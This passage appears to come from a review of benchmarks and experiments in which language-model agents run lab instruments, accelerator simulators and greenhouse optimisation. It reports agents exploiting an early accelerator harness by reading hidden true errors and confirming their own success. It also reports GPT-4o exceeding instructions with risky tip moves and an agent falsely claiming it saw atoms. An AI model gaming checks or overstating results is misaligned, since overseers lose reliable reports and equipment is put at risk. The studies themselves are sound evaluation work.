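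On the relay, neither conventional method got the beam past the third mirror in any run. The optimiser's score was the negative distance between the beam and the centre of the last camera, and any setting that left the camera dark scored −1,000,000. Every measurement therefore returned that same score, an extreme case of the plateau described earlier. When all the results are equal, a Gaussian process predicts that value everywhere, and only its uncertainty varies. Expected improvement then favours settings far from those already tried, so the search scatters points through the space.

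Randomly scattered settings had almost no chance of success. According to the relay prompt, one motor turn tilts a mirror by 0.027 radians and the limit is 30,000 steps in either direction. A mirror can therefore swing the beam by about 0.4 radians, or 80 to 110 millimetres at the distance of the next mirror, which is 25 millimetres wide. A random setting hits the next mirror perhaps 1% to 2% of the time, and reaching the fourth mirror takes three hits in a row, so the odds are a few in a million. The optimiser had 100 attempts. Even a lucky hit might not have helped much, because the gap of nearly a million points between a hit and a miss would have dwarfed the differences between hits.

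By moving the camera, the agent replaced one search over eight motors with four searches over two motors each, with the beam visible in every search. This gave it an advantage over an optimiser whose camera stays at the end of the line. The result is weaker evidence of an advantage over optimisers in general, because nobody tested the obvious alternative, a short script that moves the camera down the path and runs Bayesian optimisation at each position. The simulated relay also used only the nine starting states from which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in the laboratory, but this hardly matters because the other methods failed from all nine.

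### How much the prompts supplied

Lopez and colleagues claim that general-purpose models can control experiments like these when given guidance written for the task. The condition matters because the guidance was detailed.

| Supplied in the prompt | Interferometer | Cavity | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor limits | yes | yes | yes |
| Link between motors and screen directions | none | axis given, but not the sign | none |
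| Motor sensitivity | steps per turn | none | steps and tilt per turn, and about 2,000 steps as a first probe |
| Order of work | one beam, then the other | a separate straight-line fit for each axis | left to the agent |
| How to check the result | seven-step procedure | six rules, ending with a test on all four sides | a centred spot at the last station |

On the interferometer, GPT-5.6 Sol pushed each beam away and brought it back before stopping, as step 7 of its instructions required. The instructions also called for the two-sided measurements on the cavity and the rejection of fixed features. These runs show that a strong model can carry out such a procedure through a camera, but not that it would have thought of the procedure itself. Claude, by contrast, often failed to carry out its own written plans in the diode test.

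Every run in the study included the guidance. Repeating the runs from the same ten starting states, with only a description of the apparatus and the motor limits, would show how much of the performance comes from the model and how much from the prompt. This would take little extra effort because the equipment already runs unattended. The cavity suits this test best because the models' scores there could either rise or fall.

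The relay comes closest to such a test. The two models aligned it in 19 of 20 runs, although the prompt prescribed no order of work or checking procedure. They seem to have decided on their own to move the camera upstream, but the prompt strongly hinted at this by listing the stations in the order the beam reaches them and explaining that light downstream depends on the earlier mirrors.

### An early benchmark on an atomic force microscope

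An atomic force microscope probes a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected one to a system called AILA, in which a language model plans the work and assigns it to one agent that runs the microscope and another that analyses the data. Their benchmark, AFMBench, has 100 tasks. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each attempted every task three times. All four models have long been superseded, so the types of failure are now more relevant than the scores.

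GPT-4o made an error in 29% of its 300 attempts, and the other models in 52% to 67%. Most of GPT-4o's errors were faulty code in the Python scripts the agent wrote to operate the microscope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common error was giving a job to the wrong agent. In 5.7% of attempts, GPT-4o departed from its instructions, sometimes by doing more than it was asked. When told only to change the cantilever (the flexible arm), it also moved the tip in risky ways. The researchers call this "sleepwalking". A test that checks only the final result can miss it, because that result may still be correct.

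An earlier version of the study, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), reported 20 errors for GPT-4o and 45 for GPT-3.5 on the 100 tasks, which implies one attempt at each. In the published version, which used three attempts per task, the error rates rose to 29% and 67%. On the tasks that combined documentation with image analysis, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 80% to 23%, partly because the published version counted a task as solved only if all three attempts worked. That rule cannot explain the higher error rates, which count each attempt separately. The earlier results were therefore probably better by chance, unless the researchers also changed the system between versions.

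AFMBench contains little closed-loop control. Only 66 of its tasks involved the agent that runs the microscope, and only four used the tool that tunes the imaging settings from one scan to the next. In a separate demonstration, AILA tuned the three gains of the microscope's feedback circuit by running a genetic algorithm, which derives new settings from the best earlier ones. The similarity between the forward and backward scans, where 1 is a perfect match, started between 0.39 and 0.77 and reached 0.82 after 15 rounds of three images. The language model chose the tool and the algorithm chose the settings, so this is evidence about a language model supervising an optimiser.

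### Why one microscope score predicts little about the next

Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested agents on X-ray microscopes made by their employer, Zeiss. They recorded 1,949 runs of 53 tests with 105 configurations, which differed in the model, the number of agents, and the documents the agents could look up. They ran the large sweeps on a simulator and the final checks on a real microscope. The models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.1, are out of date.

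They trained a statistical model to predict whether a given configuration would pass a given test. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, but only 0.55 for tests the model had never seen. Knowing which configuration did best on 52 microscope tasks hardly helped predict which would do best on the fifty-third. The same caution applies to the optics results, where the ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini changed between two mirror-alignment tasks in the same laboratory.

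Pairs of agents tended to fail by exceeding the limits on time or number of calls. Single agents more often finished the job but failed because they had not used the exact tool the test expected, so some of their failures may have been correct measurements. Adding agents did not consistently improve results here. On AFMBench, GPT-4o did better with several agents (70%) than with one (58%), but that comparison covered only ten tasks.

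On the real microscope, the agent had to position a plastic block about 29 millimetres across, measure it, find the exposure time that gave a target brightness, start a scan and count the pores larger than a millimetre. Over three repeats, counting the pores was the least reliable step, and the agent wrote new analysis code for it every time. Moving the sample and calculating the geometry were more reliable because the agent only had to call tested programs that did the arithmetic.

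### A microscope tip that nobody can see

In alignment tasks, the same command usually has the same effect each time. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a task where this is not the case. A scanning tunnelling microscope images single atoms by measuring a tiny current between a surface and a very sharp metal tip. The arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip determines whether the image is good, but no instrument reading shows it directly. Operators try to repair a bad tip by pressing it gently into the surface or sending a voltage pulse through it, then take another image to see whether the tip got better or worse. This can take hours.

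A human expert first taught the agents the procedures and corrected them as they worked, and the agents stored what they learned in 40 notes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were then the main models on the task. In the runs without further help, the tips had been deliberately damaged. One of these runs took 71 minutes to produce a tip that resolved the atoms. In another, Claude Opus 5 did the same with a different tip in 116 minutes. During that run, a 5-volt pulse made the tip worse, and a second, identical pulse sharpened it.

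A human expert checked the final images, and the researchers calculated how far the regular pattern of atoms stood out from the background. That score rose from 20.7 to 295 in the first run and reached 79.5 in the second. These two successes, from different starting states on different tips, show that recent models can do a job that used to need an expert at the controls, after an expert has taught them on the same microscope. They give almost no information about how often the models would succeed.

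In one failed trial, the researchers deliberately bent a tip and loaded it without telling the agent. The agent first reported that it could see the atoms, but the operator rejected this. It then worked through all its procedures, noticed odd spikes in the current over smooth areas, suggested that the tip had a second point, and stopped without success. It never suggested that the tip was bent. The human operator then took over and could not get a good image either, so the readings may not have been enough for anyone to identify the fault.

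With a new, straight tip, the agent failed again after 222 minutes and recommended replacing the tip. An operator instead turned the sample holder 120 degrees by hand to expose a fresh area. The agent succeeded 29 minutes later with one mild adjustment to the tip, which had probably been nearly good enough already. The obstacle was a dirty surface, and the agent had no command for reaching a clean one.

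### Motors that do not move as commanded

The same microscope had an unplanned fault when the motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed. The agent noticed that something was wrong, guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, and commanded longer movements. It later recognised that it could not use its count of commanded steps to determine how far the tip had moved, but it did not work out that the motor had jammed.

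The operator told the agent, and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, the usual remedy. The software could have changed that voltage, but the researchers had disabled the command for safety. As with the laser diode's compliance voltage, the agent was not searching the setting that mattered, and this time it had no way to change it. Even after the voltage was raised, 6,000 commanded steps moved the tip by about 6.5 nanometres, though the agent eventually finished with an image that passed the expert's check.

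Being told about the jam at the start helped Claude Opus 5 but not GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Opus 5 made four short moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result after each. GPT-5.4 mini, given the same prompt, began with short moves but went up to 3,000 steps at a time and failed. Each model had only one run, so the difference could be chance, although one would expect a smaller model to do worse.

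An agent on an X-ray beamline recovered from a milder motor fault. A team that included researchers at Northeastern University and the SLAC accelerator laboratory published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. According to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026), the agent used an off-the-shelf language model to send commands to a diffractometer, which turns a crystal in an X-ray beam and records how the rays scatter. The agent had to work out which way the crystal was facing. Partway through, a motor that orients the sample developed an unexpected problem, which Cheng and colleagues describe as an offset. The agent noticed the error, corrected for it and used the correction in later steps.

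A constant offset is much easier to handle than a jam. If a reflection that should appear at 20.0 degrees turns up at 20.4, and the next one is also 0.4 degrees too high, the agent can add 0.4 to every later command. With a jammed motor, the error is not fixed, so the agent has to measure the motor's position after every move. Northeastern University reports neither the number of runs nor a failure rate, so this single reported recovery does not show how often the agent would catch such a fault or mistake a normal reading for one.

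## Simulated instruments and tests of single steps

To find out how often an agent notices a jammed motor, a tester has to jam the motor many times. This is easy in a simulator, a program that calculates how an instrument would respond to each command. Every run can start from the same state, and the tester knows the true value of everything the agent has to work out.

Hellert's study of start-up procedures for an accelerator compared three models in nine campaigns of up to 100 candidate procedures each. The harness tried each candidate on 50 simulated machines with different faults, for a total of up to 45,000 start-ups. A 32-core workstation ran each set of 50 in one to three minutes.

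Because the harness had planted the faults, it could also score how well a procedure found them. In a harder version of the task, about one beam-position monitor in twenty was dead. The score for this fault was the number of dead monitors found minus the number of false alarms, all divided by the total number of dead monitors. A procedure that flagged four of five dead monitors and one working monitor would score (4 − 1) / 5, or 0.6. On a real accelerator, calculating this score would require first finding the dead monitors some other way.

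But a simulator reproduces only the behaviour its programmers put in. Hellert's list of errors includes misaligned magnets, wrong calibrations, noisy monitors and a beam that arrives in a slightly different place at each injection. It does not include slow drift or magnetic hysteresis, which makes a magnet's field depend on whether the current rose or fell to its present value. Simulated equipment also cannot be damaged. In the accelerator test by Kaiser and colleagues, random search's average error of 7.7 millimetres did no harm, but a real beam that far off course could hit the wall of its pipe.

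Agents can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. In an early version of Hellert's harness, beam injections counted against a procedure, but other operations that would take as long on a real machine did not. The agents could also read the true alignment errors. In another version, a procedure could in effect confirm its own success, so a beam that survived one turn of the ring counted as having survived 500. The final harness counts all these operations, hides the true errors and checks independently whether the beam has survived.

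### Five magnets and a lenient threshold

The accelerator test by Kaiser and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good example of how a success threshold can mislead.

The simulated machine was a section of ARES, an electron accelerator at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg. Three of its five magnets are quadrupoles, which squeeze the beam in one direction and spread it in the other. The other two steer the beam, one vertically and the other horizontally. A screen at the end shows the beam as a spot, which gives four measurements: horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. The settings interact because a quadrupole also steers any beam that passes through it off-centre, and the simulated quadrupoles were misaligned by amounts not given in the prompts.

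The researchers tested 14 models with up to four prompts each, for 34 combinations in all. They ran each combination nine times, for up to 50 steps per run, with the runs spread over three versions of the task that differed in the target, the misalignments, the incoming beam and the initial magnet settings.

A run counted as successful if it reduced the mean error of the four measurements by at least 40 micrometres, which is twice the real screen's margin of error and therefore clearly measurable. GPT-4 Turbo with its best prompt, Bayesian optimisation and the optimiser trained by reinforcement learning each succeeded in all nine runs. But the average final error was 962 micrometres for GPT-4 Turbo, 100 for Bayesian optimisation and 16 for the trained optimiser, compared with 1,967 when the magnets were left alone.

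A run can pass with the beam still far from its target because the threshold of 40 micrometres is only 2% of the average starting error. A run that reduced the error from 1,967 to 1,927 micrometres would pass. GPT-4 Turbo reduced the error by about 25 times the threshold on average, but the remaining error was still 48 times the smallest the screen could detect.

Kaiser and colleagues also called a combination "partially successful" if at least six of its nine runs passed, which is weak evidence of skill. A model that changed the magnets only slightly and improved the beam half the time by luck would have a 25% chance of passing at least six of nine runs, so one would expect eight or nine partial successes among 34 such combinations. The study found ten, besides the three combinations that passed every run. One of the ten was Orca 2 7B, a small model whose replies the software could read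 for only four steps on average. The chance of passing all nine runs by luck is 1 in 512, so the three perfect results, all from OpenAI models, show some ability.

The trained optimiser had an advantage because it had learned this task in simulation and was also tested there. Its 16-micrometre result is also below the accuracy of the real screen, so an operator could not have confirmed its full lead.

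### A prompt without the physics

The four prompts differed in how much they told the model about the accelerator. Kaiser and colleagues tried all four on only three models.

| Prompt | What it contained | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | The magnets' types and ranges, the target, and past settings with all four measurements | 2,647 | 1,321 | 1,452 |
| Explained | The same, and how each magnet affects the beam | 2,184 | 1,606 | 1,665 |
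| Chain-of-thought | The same as the explained prompt, and a request to reason before answering | 1,337 | 1,775 | 955 |
| Optimisation | Five named variables, and past settings with one number to minimise | 962 | 1,901 | 3,180 |

The scores are mean final errors in micrometres, so anything above 1,967 is worse than doing nothing. On the study's other two measures, which adjust for the starting error, the best combination of model and prompt was GPT-4 Turbo with the optimisation prompt, which did not mention an accelerator. Explaining the magnets helped GPT-4 Turbo a little and made the two smaller models worse, though the differences are small compared with the spread between runs.

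The researchers suggested that the extra text made it harder for a model to find the past results and the target in the prompt. The optimisation prompt also added the four errors together and listed past attempts from worst to best, whereas the other prompts left the model to judge from four separate measurements which attempt had been closest. It also dropped an instruction to prefer smooth changes. Because the prompts differed in several ways, the result does not show that knowing the physics was harmful.

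The explanations were also of little practical use. They stated that increasing the angle of one magnet steers the beam to the right, but not by how much. To calculate a setting, a model needs the sensitivity, in millimetres on the screen per milliradian of steering. Numbers may also have helped in the diode test, where the only prompt that kept a working diode from lasing included a range for the threshold current. A fairer test of hardware knowledge would add measured sensitivities to the optimisation prompt and change nothing else. It would also be cheap, since a run with GPT-4 Turbo and that prompt cost about 74 cents in April 2024.

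Later accelerator work has mostly used the model for other tasks. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes agents that coordinate whole experiments, including data retrieval and analysis. *Brilliance* (2026) describes an agent that writes accelerator simulations using expert modules, which package physics knowledge as reusable tools.

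Hellert tested which form of knowledge helps an agent capture a beam with as few injections as possible. A beam counted as captured if at least 80 of 100 simulated particles survived 500 turns of the ring. The agent began with a program that could not capture the beam. Hellert gave it six short documents on the relevant physics, a library of runnable routines for steps such as steering the beam through its first turn, both, or neither. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran four campaigns of 40 experiments under every condition.

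The library mattered far more than the documents. With the library, both models needed between tens and the low hundreds of injections, with or without the documents. With the documents alone, most campaigns took hundreds of injections. With neither, Haiku essentially never captured the beam, although it wrote far more code. Sonnet always captured it, but needed roughly ten times as many injections as with the library.

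This fits the magnet result, since general explanations had little effect in either study. But Hellert's library came from a published procedure for starting up this same machine, so it contained much of the answer, and the agents were writing procedures instead of choosing settings. The result is therefore better evidence about whether to supply tested code than about how to describe an instrument in a prompt.

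When the agents started from the complete expert procedure, which needs 207.5 injections on average, the best Sonnet campaign cut this to 20.3, the best Opus 4.6 campaign to 27.5 and the best Haiku campaign to 53.6. Most of the saving came from removing cautious or redundant steps. Some of that caution may be worth keeping on a real machine. The experts designed their procedure to be robust through the whole start-up, not to save injections, and a simulator can't show the value of precautions against problems it doesn't simulate.

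### Eight instruments in a browser

Many laboratory instruments can only be operated through their own control software, by clicking buttons and dragging sliders. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight of them as web pages, including two kinds of electron microscope, a light microscope and an X-ray diffractometer. The agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, and replies with a mouse or keyboard action.

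The researchers divided the work on these instruments into 96 subtasks, such as closing a vacuum chamber or focusing an image. The harness started each subtask with the simulator in the state it would have reached if all the earlier steps had gone well. Each agent had two attempts at each subtask, with at most 50 actions per attempt.

The best agent, GPT-5.5 inside a system called GTA1 that plans and checks its actions, averaged 0.814, while people scored 0.924. The best model without such a system, ByteDance's Seed-1.6, scored 0.763. These systems did not always help. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.620 without one and 0.456 inside a system other than GTA1.

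| Type of subtask | GTA1 with GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 alone | Seed-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and loading samples | 94% | 82% | 97% |
| Activating and aligning components | 64% | 50% | 59% |
| Configuring the measurement | 87% | 82% | 67% |
| Running the experiment | 79% | 71% | 82% |
| Processing and saving results | 75% | 75% | 81% |

Activation and alignment was the weakest type for nine of the 12 agents, although it includes easy steps such as switching on a lamp. Six of the 96 subtasks required the agent to align or centre something by moving it and watching the result, for example centring a laser spot on a detector. GTA1 succeeded in four of its 12 attempts at these, and the other 11 agents failed all 132 of theirs. Focusing gave more mixed results. Eight agents brought the scanning electron microscope into focus both times, but none could focus the edge of the diaphragm in the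 light microscope.

These failures are surprising given the real optics experiments, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash aligned mirrors in most of their runs. But those models are newer, and they had detailed instructions and commands that moved a motor by a stated number of steps. In the browser, an agent has to find the right control in a screenshot and drag or click it accurately, so a low score may reflect difficulty using the mouse as much as poor judgement about the beam. Some of the checks may also be too strict, since people scored 0.857 on the instrument with the laser and detector, equivalent to failing two of its 14 subtasks. The step-by-step results cover only the agents, so they don't show where people lost points.

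Zou and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 carry out each complete workflow ten times from the beginning. It succeeded in 80% of runs on atom probe tomography, which maps the atoms in a sample, 70% on an X-ray method for identifying elements and 60% on X-ray diffraction. It failed all ten runs on each of the other five instruments, though a true success rate of up to 31% on any one of them is still compatible with that result. Its average success rate across the eight instruments was 26.3%, compared with 72.6% on the separate subtasks.

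The researchers attribute the drop to errors that accumulate over a long workflow. The cause may be simpler for the five instruments with no successes. Their tables show that each of these instruments has at least two subtasks that GPT-5.5 failed in both separate attempts, and one step that the model cannot do is enough to stop every run.

On X-ray diffraction, the whole-workflow and subtask results conflict. GPT-5.5 completed the whole workflow six times in ten, but when three of its required steps were tested separately, it failed both attempts at each one. These steps were choosing the specimen, setting the angles and starting the scan. If its true success rate on each step were at least 60%, the probability of failing all six attempts would be at most 0.4%. The artificially prepared states may have made those steps harder, or the checks may have missed some successes. Either way, a tester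 who had only the subtask scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about GPT-5.5's ability to operate this instrument.

The simulated instruments also respond more predictably than real ones. Zou and colleagues say their simulators cannot fully capture hardware delays, uncertain calibration, safety constraints and real laboratory failures.

### Comparing what the code does

Other tests isolate one part of the cycle. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could turn a scientist's request into correct control code for an X-ray beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

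Two programs can look different and do the same thing, or differ by one character and send a motor the wrong way. The researchers therefore ran each program on a digital twin, a simulator built to match a particular instrument. The twin accepts the beamline's real control software and keeps track of motor positions. Whenever a program changes a setting, the twin records the name of the setting, its new value and the time. This record is the execution trace. The scoring software lines up the trace from the model's code with the trace from a reference program and calculates the share of changes that match. For tasks that don't involve temperature, the score is

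0.8 × share of matching changes + 0.2 × timing score.

If the temperature changes, the weights are 0.6 for matching changes, 0.2 for timing and 0.2 for how closely the temperature follows the reference.

One request was to move a sample by 5.8 and align it. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the move correctly but then called "aligned", which does not exist, instead of "align". Half of the changes matched and the timing was perfect, so the score was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60%.

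The benchmark had 116 simple tasks of one or a few commands and 20 complex ones with loops, and 31 models attempted each task three times. Most of the leading commercial models, now old, scored above 95% on the simple tasks and between 80% and 91% on the complex ones. When only a near-perfect match counted as a pass, most of them passed 33% to 60% of the complex tasks. Two beamline scientists, who had first debugged their code on the twin, scored 93.5% and 84.6%, and passed 55% and 40% under the strict rule.

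Even the scientists failed about half the tasks under that rule because many requests have more than one good answer. Asked to scan a grid of points, GPT-5 wrote a zigzag path that wastes less movement than the reference program's path, and scored 65%. Athene-v2, an open model, scored 53% on the same request, but its code was wrong. It used commands for relative moves where it needed absolute positions, so each move added to the last. By the end, the sample would have been 1.8 millimetres along one axis and 3.6 along the other, instead of 0.3 and 0.6. The scores differ by only 12 points, but with Athene-v2's code the X-rays might have missed the sample altogether.

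The length of the documentation also mattered. Qwen2.5-Coder scored over 98% on simple tasks when the prompt described the beamline in about 2,000 words, and 38% when the prompt used a fuller description of 5,000 words. Extra information about the hardware can hurt a weak model more than it helps, as may have happened with the magnet explanations.

### Reading calibration plots

*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the other half of the cycle, interpreting a measurement. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which need frequent recalibration because their properties drift. In one common experiment, a laboratory applies control pulses of increasing length to a qubit and plots how often it flips. The plot should show a wave, and the spacing of its peaks gives the pulse length that flips the qubit once. If the plot covers too short a range, or its points are too far apart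 to show the wave, the calculated length will be wrong.

The benchmark has 243 samples, 186 simulated and 57 from real hardware, covering 22 families of experiments. Models answered six questions about each sample, ranging from describing the plot to judging whether the calibration had worked and what to change. The best of the 17 general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 72.3 out of 100. NVIDIA, which led the study, also trained a model for this work, and it averaged 74.7.

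Models were much better at describing plots than at diagnosing the experiments, scoring 65 to 91 on description and 37 to 75 on diagnosis. When an experiment had used poor settings, the models called the result normal in 60.7% of cases. Of all their wrong diagnoses, 85% were false reports of success.

All the diagnosis prompts already explained in words what the experiment measured and what success looked like. Adding one labelled plot for each possible outcome raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's diagnosis score from 71.2 to 89.8 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 60.5 to 89.4, but the open model Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by 18.4 points. A laboratory could supply such examples from its own past calibrations. Like the library of routines in the accelerator study, they are easier to use than a general description.

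### Commands without readings, readings without commands

A model could get full marks on both tests and still be unable to run an experiment. EnvTrace tests open-loop control. The model writes its code once and gets no measurement back, because the digital twin does not produce detector images or simulate heat flow precisely. In QCalEval, every question is a separate conversation, and the model's recommendations are never carried out.

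In the laser diode run at 3 volts, Claude sent valid commands and read the light correctly, so each step could have passed its own test. Neither test would have caught its failure to investigate why the light did not change.

Single-step scores also do not determine how well an agent will work in a closed loop. Cao and colleagues note that each qubit needs dozens of characterisation experiments, and that the result of one can invalidate others. An agent that diagnosed each plot correctly 90% of the time would get through 24 plots without a mistake only 8% of the time. But a closed loop gives it chances to recover, because a wrong adjustment usually makes the next plot look worse. The chance of recovery depends on the kind of error. An agent that mistakes a good result for a bad one loses some time repeating the measurement, but one that mistakes a bad result for a good one stops looking for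 the problem. Most of the wrong diagnoses in QCalEval were bad results mistaken for good ones.

A better test would join the two halves by having the simulator return a realistic measurement after every command. Van der Vleuten and colleagues suggest adding simulated X-ray data to their twin, and cite an agent that has already worked with calculated diffraction signals. Programmers would still have to build the right faults into such a simulator. A simulated laser diode, for example, would reproduce the failure at 3 volts only if they had included the compliance voltage.

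## Searches with few and costly experiments

Hellert's simulated start-ups took minutes, but many real experiments take an hour, a day or a whole season, so an agent may get only tens of measurements. With so few, the first guess matters much more, and a single wasted experiment uses up a noticeable share of the total.

In Chan and Mora Jimenez's study, the language model's typical first proposal beat 91.7% of randomly chosen settings. The chance that n random settings all do worse than such a proposal is 0.917ⁿ, which falls to one half at n = 8. By this rough calculation, the proposal is about as good as the best of eight random measurements. Eight measurements are half of a budget of 16 but less than 1% of a budget of 1,000.

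### A greenhouse year with room for eight crops

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests agents on a search of this kind. The agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. A crop takes 180 days, followed by two days of cleaning, so each compartment can grow two crops, for a total of eight. The agent can stop a crop early, but it then loses the crop and never learns what it would have earned. For each crop it chooses six settings: the day and night temperatures, the carbon dioxide level, the hours of artificial light and two thresholds for opening the vents. The plants and the building differ from site to site in ways the agent has to discover.

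At the end of the year, the agent recommends one combination of settings. A separate program uses those settings to grow a January crop and a July crop in each of three weather years withheld from the agent. The score is the average profit margin in euros per square metre.

Ding and Feng fixed the sample size and the statistical tests before the main run. Three cheap models each ran two campaigns on each of 48 new sites. Before each campaign, the model recommended settings without any experiments, and this first guess was scored. One baseline was a standard grower's setting, used all year without experiments. The other was a Bayesian optimiser that tried the grower's setting first, then searched a trust region, which is a box around the best settings found so far.

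| Method | Score before experiments | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-region optimiser | 29.34 | 33.62 | 4.28 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 1.27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 2.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 2.65 |
| Grower's setting, no experiments | 29.34 | 29.34 | 0 |

After a year of experiments, the models scored roughly the same as the grower's setting, which needed no experiments, and none of their final scores differed significantly from it. The optimiser was clearly better. On eight of the sites, it beat the grower's setting by 4.83 on average, while a long numerical search by Ding and Feng found settings that gained 7.56.

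The agents could read temperatures, growth and energy use while the crops were growing, but they almost never used these readings to decide what to plant. In 94% to 100% of campaigns, depending on the model, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished. The year therefore consisted of two batches, and the loop closed only once. The optimiser left two compartments empty until mid-season to use the early readings, but it did no better with them than without them.

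In one year-long campaign, DeepSeek's first guess earned 22.45 and 20.49 in two compartments. In the second half of the year, DeepSeek tried a combination with much more light, heat and carbon dioxide, which lost 15.58, and a frugal one, which earned 8.79. It then recommended its first guess. The two later trials were so far from the first guess that they gave almost no information about whether a small change would have improved it.

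### A good start or a good search

Ding and Feng point out that the optimiser had two advantages the language models lacked. It started from the grower's setting, and its statistical model already contained patterns learned from 788 simulated crops on other sites.

Subtracting the starting scores splits each model's gap to the optimiser into the points it was behind at the start and the points it fell behind afterwards. The worse start accounts for 3.98 of DeepSeek's 5.60 points, about half of MiMo's gap and a quarter of GLM's. GLM's first guess was one point below the grower's setting, and it fell behind by the other three points during the year. This division is rough, because a poor start leaves easier improvements to find. But the optimiser started highest and still gained most, so its better start cannot fully explain its lead.

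The optimiser's knowledge of earlier crops probably mattered a great deal. In a pilot on eight sites, Ding and Feng used an ordinary Bayesian optimiser with neither advantage, and it scored 7.30 below the grower's setting. It fitted its statistical model to two to six finished crops. A model fitted this way had a typical error of 19.7 on unseen crops, worse than the 18.3 from always predicting the average of the crops so far. The version that had learned from earlier sites had an error of 11.3. The language models, relying on their general knowledge, came much closer to the grower's setting than the ordinary optimiser did, although on different sites.

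To separate the effect of a good start from that of a good search, the agent and the optimiser each need to start once from the grower's setting and once from the language model's first recommendation. Ding and Feng suggest giving the agent the grower's setting, but it is just as important to give the optimiser DeepSeek's first guess. If the optimiser still reached about 33, its result would be due to its search. If the agent reached 33 from the grower's setting, its first guess had held it back. A further run of the optimiser from the grower's setting, without the 788 earlier crops, would show what those crops contributed. None of this would be expensive, since the model calls for all the original campaigns cost about $17.

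The size of the gap is also uncertain. In the original run, a programming error scrambled the order of the optimiser's inputs. The optimiser averaged 31.10, and its lead of 1.43 over GLM was not significant. Fixing the error widened the lead to 3.99. When Ding and Feng increased the assumed heat flow between neighbouring spaces, MiMo matched the optimiser on 16 sites. The simulator also failed a check against temperatures and humidity in a real greenhouse, so these scores are poor evidence about real greenhouses.

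### When the usual choice is the wrong one

The quality of a first guess based on general knowledge depends on that knowledge. Ten of LEAPBench's 55 tasks come from controlled trials in education, and the other 45 are the biology tasks. To measure search without background knowledge, Pareto removed the variable names and compared the models with a Bayesian optimiser that used the upper confidence bound rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, beat the optimiser on 64% of the tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 11%. No model beat it on significantly more than half of the tasks.

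Restoring the variable names helped on the education tasks, where the published consensus was right, but more often hurt on the biology tasks. In six biology tasks, the most common choice in the literature was not the one the scoring model estimated to be best. The models found that best choice more often when they did not know what the variables meant. When they knew, they kept proposing the common choice even after the results favoured another.

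Training may help models learn faster. Pareto trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, on more than 5,000 recorded searches, rewarding good results early in the search. The model then did better on 14 of 21 tasks it had not seen, though an even chance of improvement on each task would produce a result at least that good 9% of the time.

### Chemists and GPT-5.1 from the same starting state

*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, University of Liverpool, 2026) used real equipment to compare a language model with experts. A mobile robot mixed 16 recipes per batch from 25 ingredients, shone light on them and measured how much hydrogen they released.

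GPT-5.1, now an old model, chose the recipes for the first 23 batches. Its prompt listed the ingredients, the permitted amounts and the likely chemistry, and came with ten files of background material. All arms started from the results of those batches. Four chemists chose the next ten batches in one arm, and GPT-5.1 chose them in two separate runs, so each arm could test 160 recipes. No arm used a conventional optimiser. The researchers then made the best recipe from each arm another 15 times.

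| Arm | Different recipes tried | Hydrogen from the best recipe (µmol per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 88 | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first run | 75 | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, second run | 64 | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' recipe was clearly better than the one from the model's second run. Its lead of 9 over the recipe from the first run could be noise (standard error about 5, p = 0.08). The 15 repeats measure only how good each recipe is, and one team and two model runs are too few to show how often chemists would win. Möller and colleagues report that the chemists spent 34.65 person-hours, against about an hour of reasoning by the model.

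The chemists planned their first six batches as a group, to test ten hypotheses, and made most of the recipes three times. They took the best recipe so far, which used one of four light-absorbing polymers called nanoCOFs, and swapped in each of the other three. They also tried pairs of nanoCOFs, acid, alkali and a range of untested solids. They then revised the plan batch by batch and used the last batch only to repeat their three best recipes. GPT-5.1 could revise its plan after every batch, so it had more feedback, but it searched a narrower region.

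### One decision repeated twenty times

To see how much chance affected the model's choices, Yeow and colleagues had GPT-5.1 propose batch 1 another 20 times with the background files and 20 times without them. They also repeated batch 24, the model's first decision after the shared history, 20 times. The robot did not make any of these recipes.

The batches that the robot made were typical of the repeats, so the experiment had not begun with an unusual sample. The repeats also show that the model learned from its results. The combination that won the first stage, which contained nanoCOF2, ascorbic acid, a platinum salt and the surfactant SDS, made up 2 of the 320 recipes proposed for batch 1 with the files and 194 of the 320 proposed for batch 24. The models in Gupta and colleagues' shuffling test showed no such learning.

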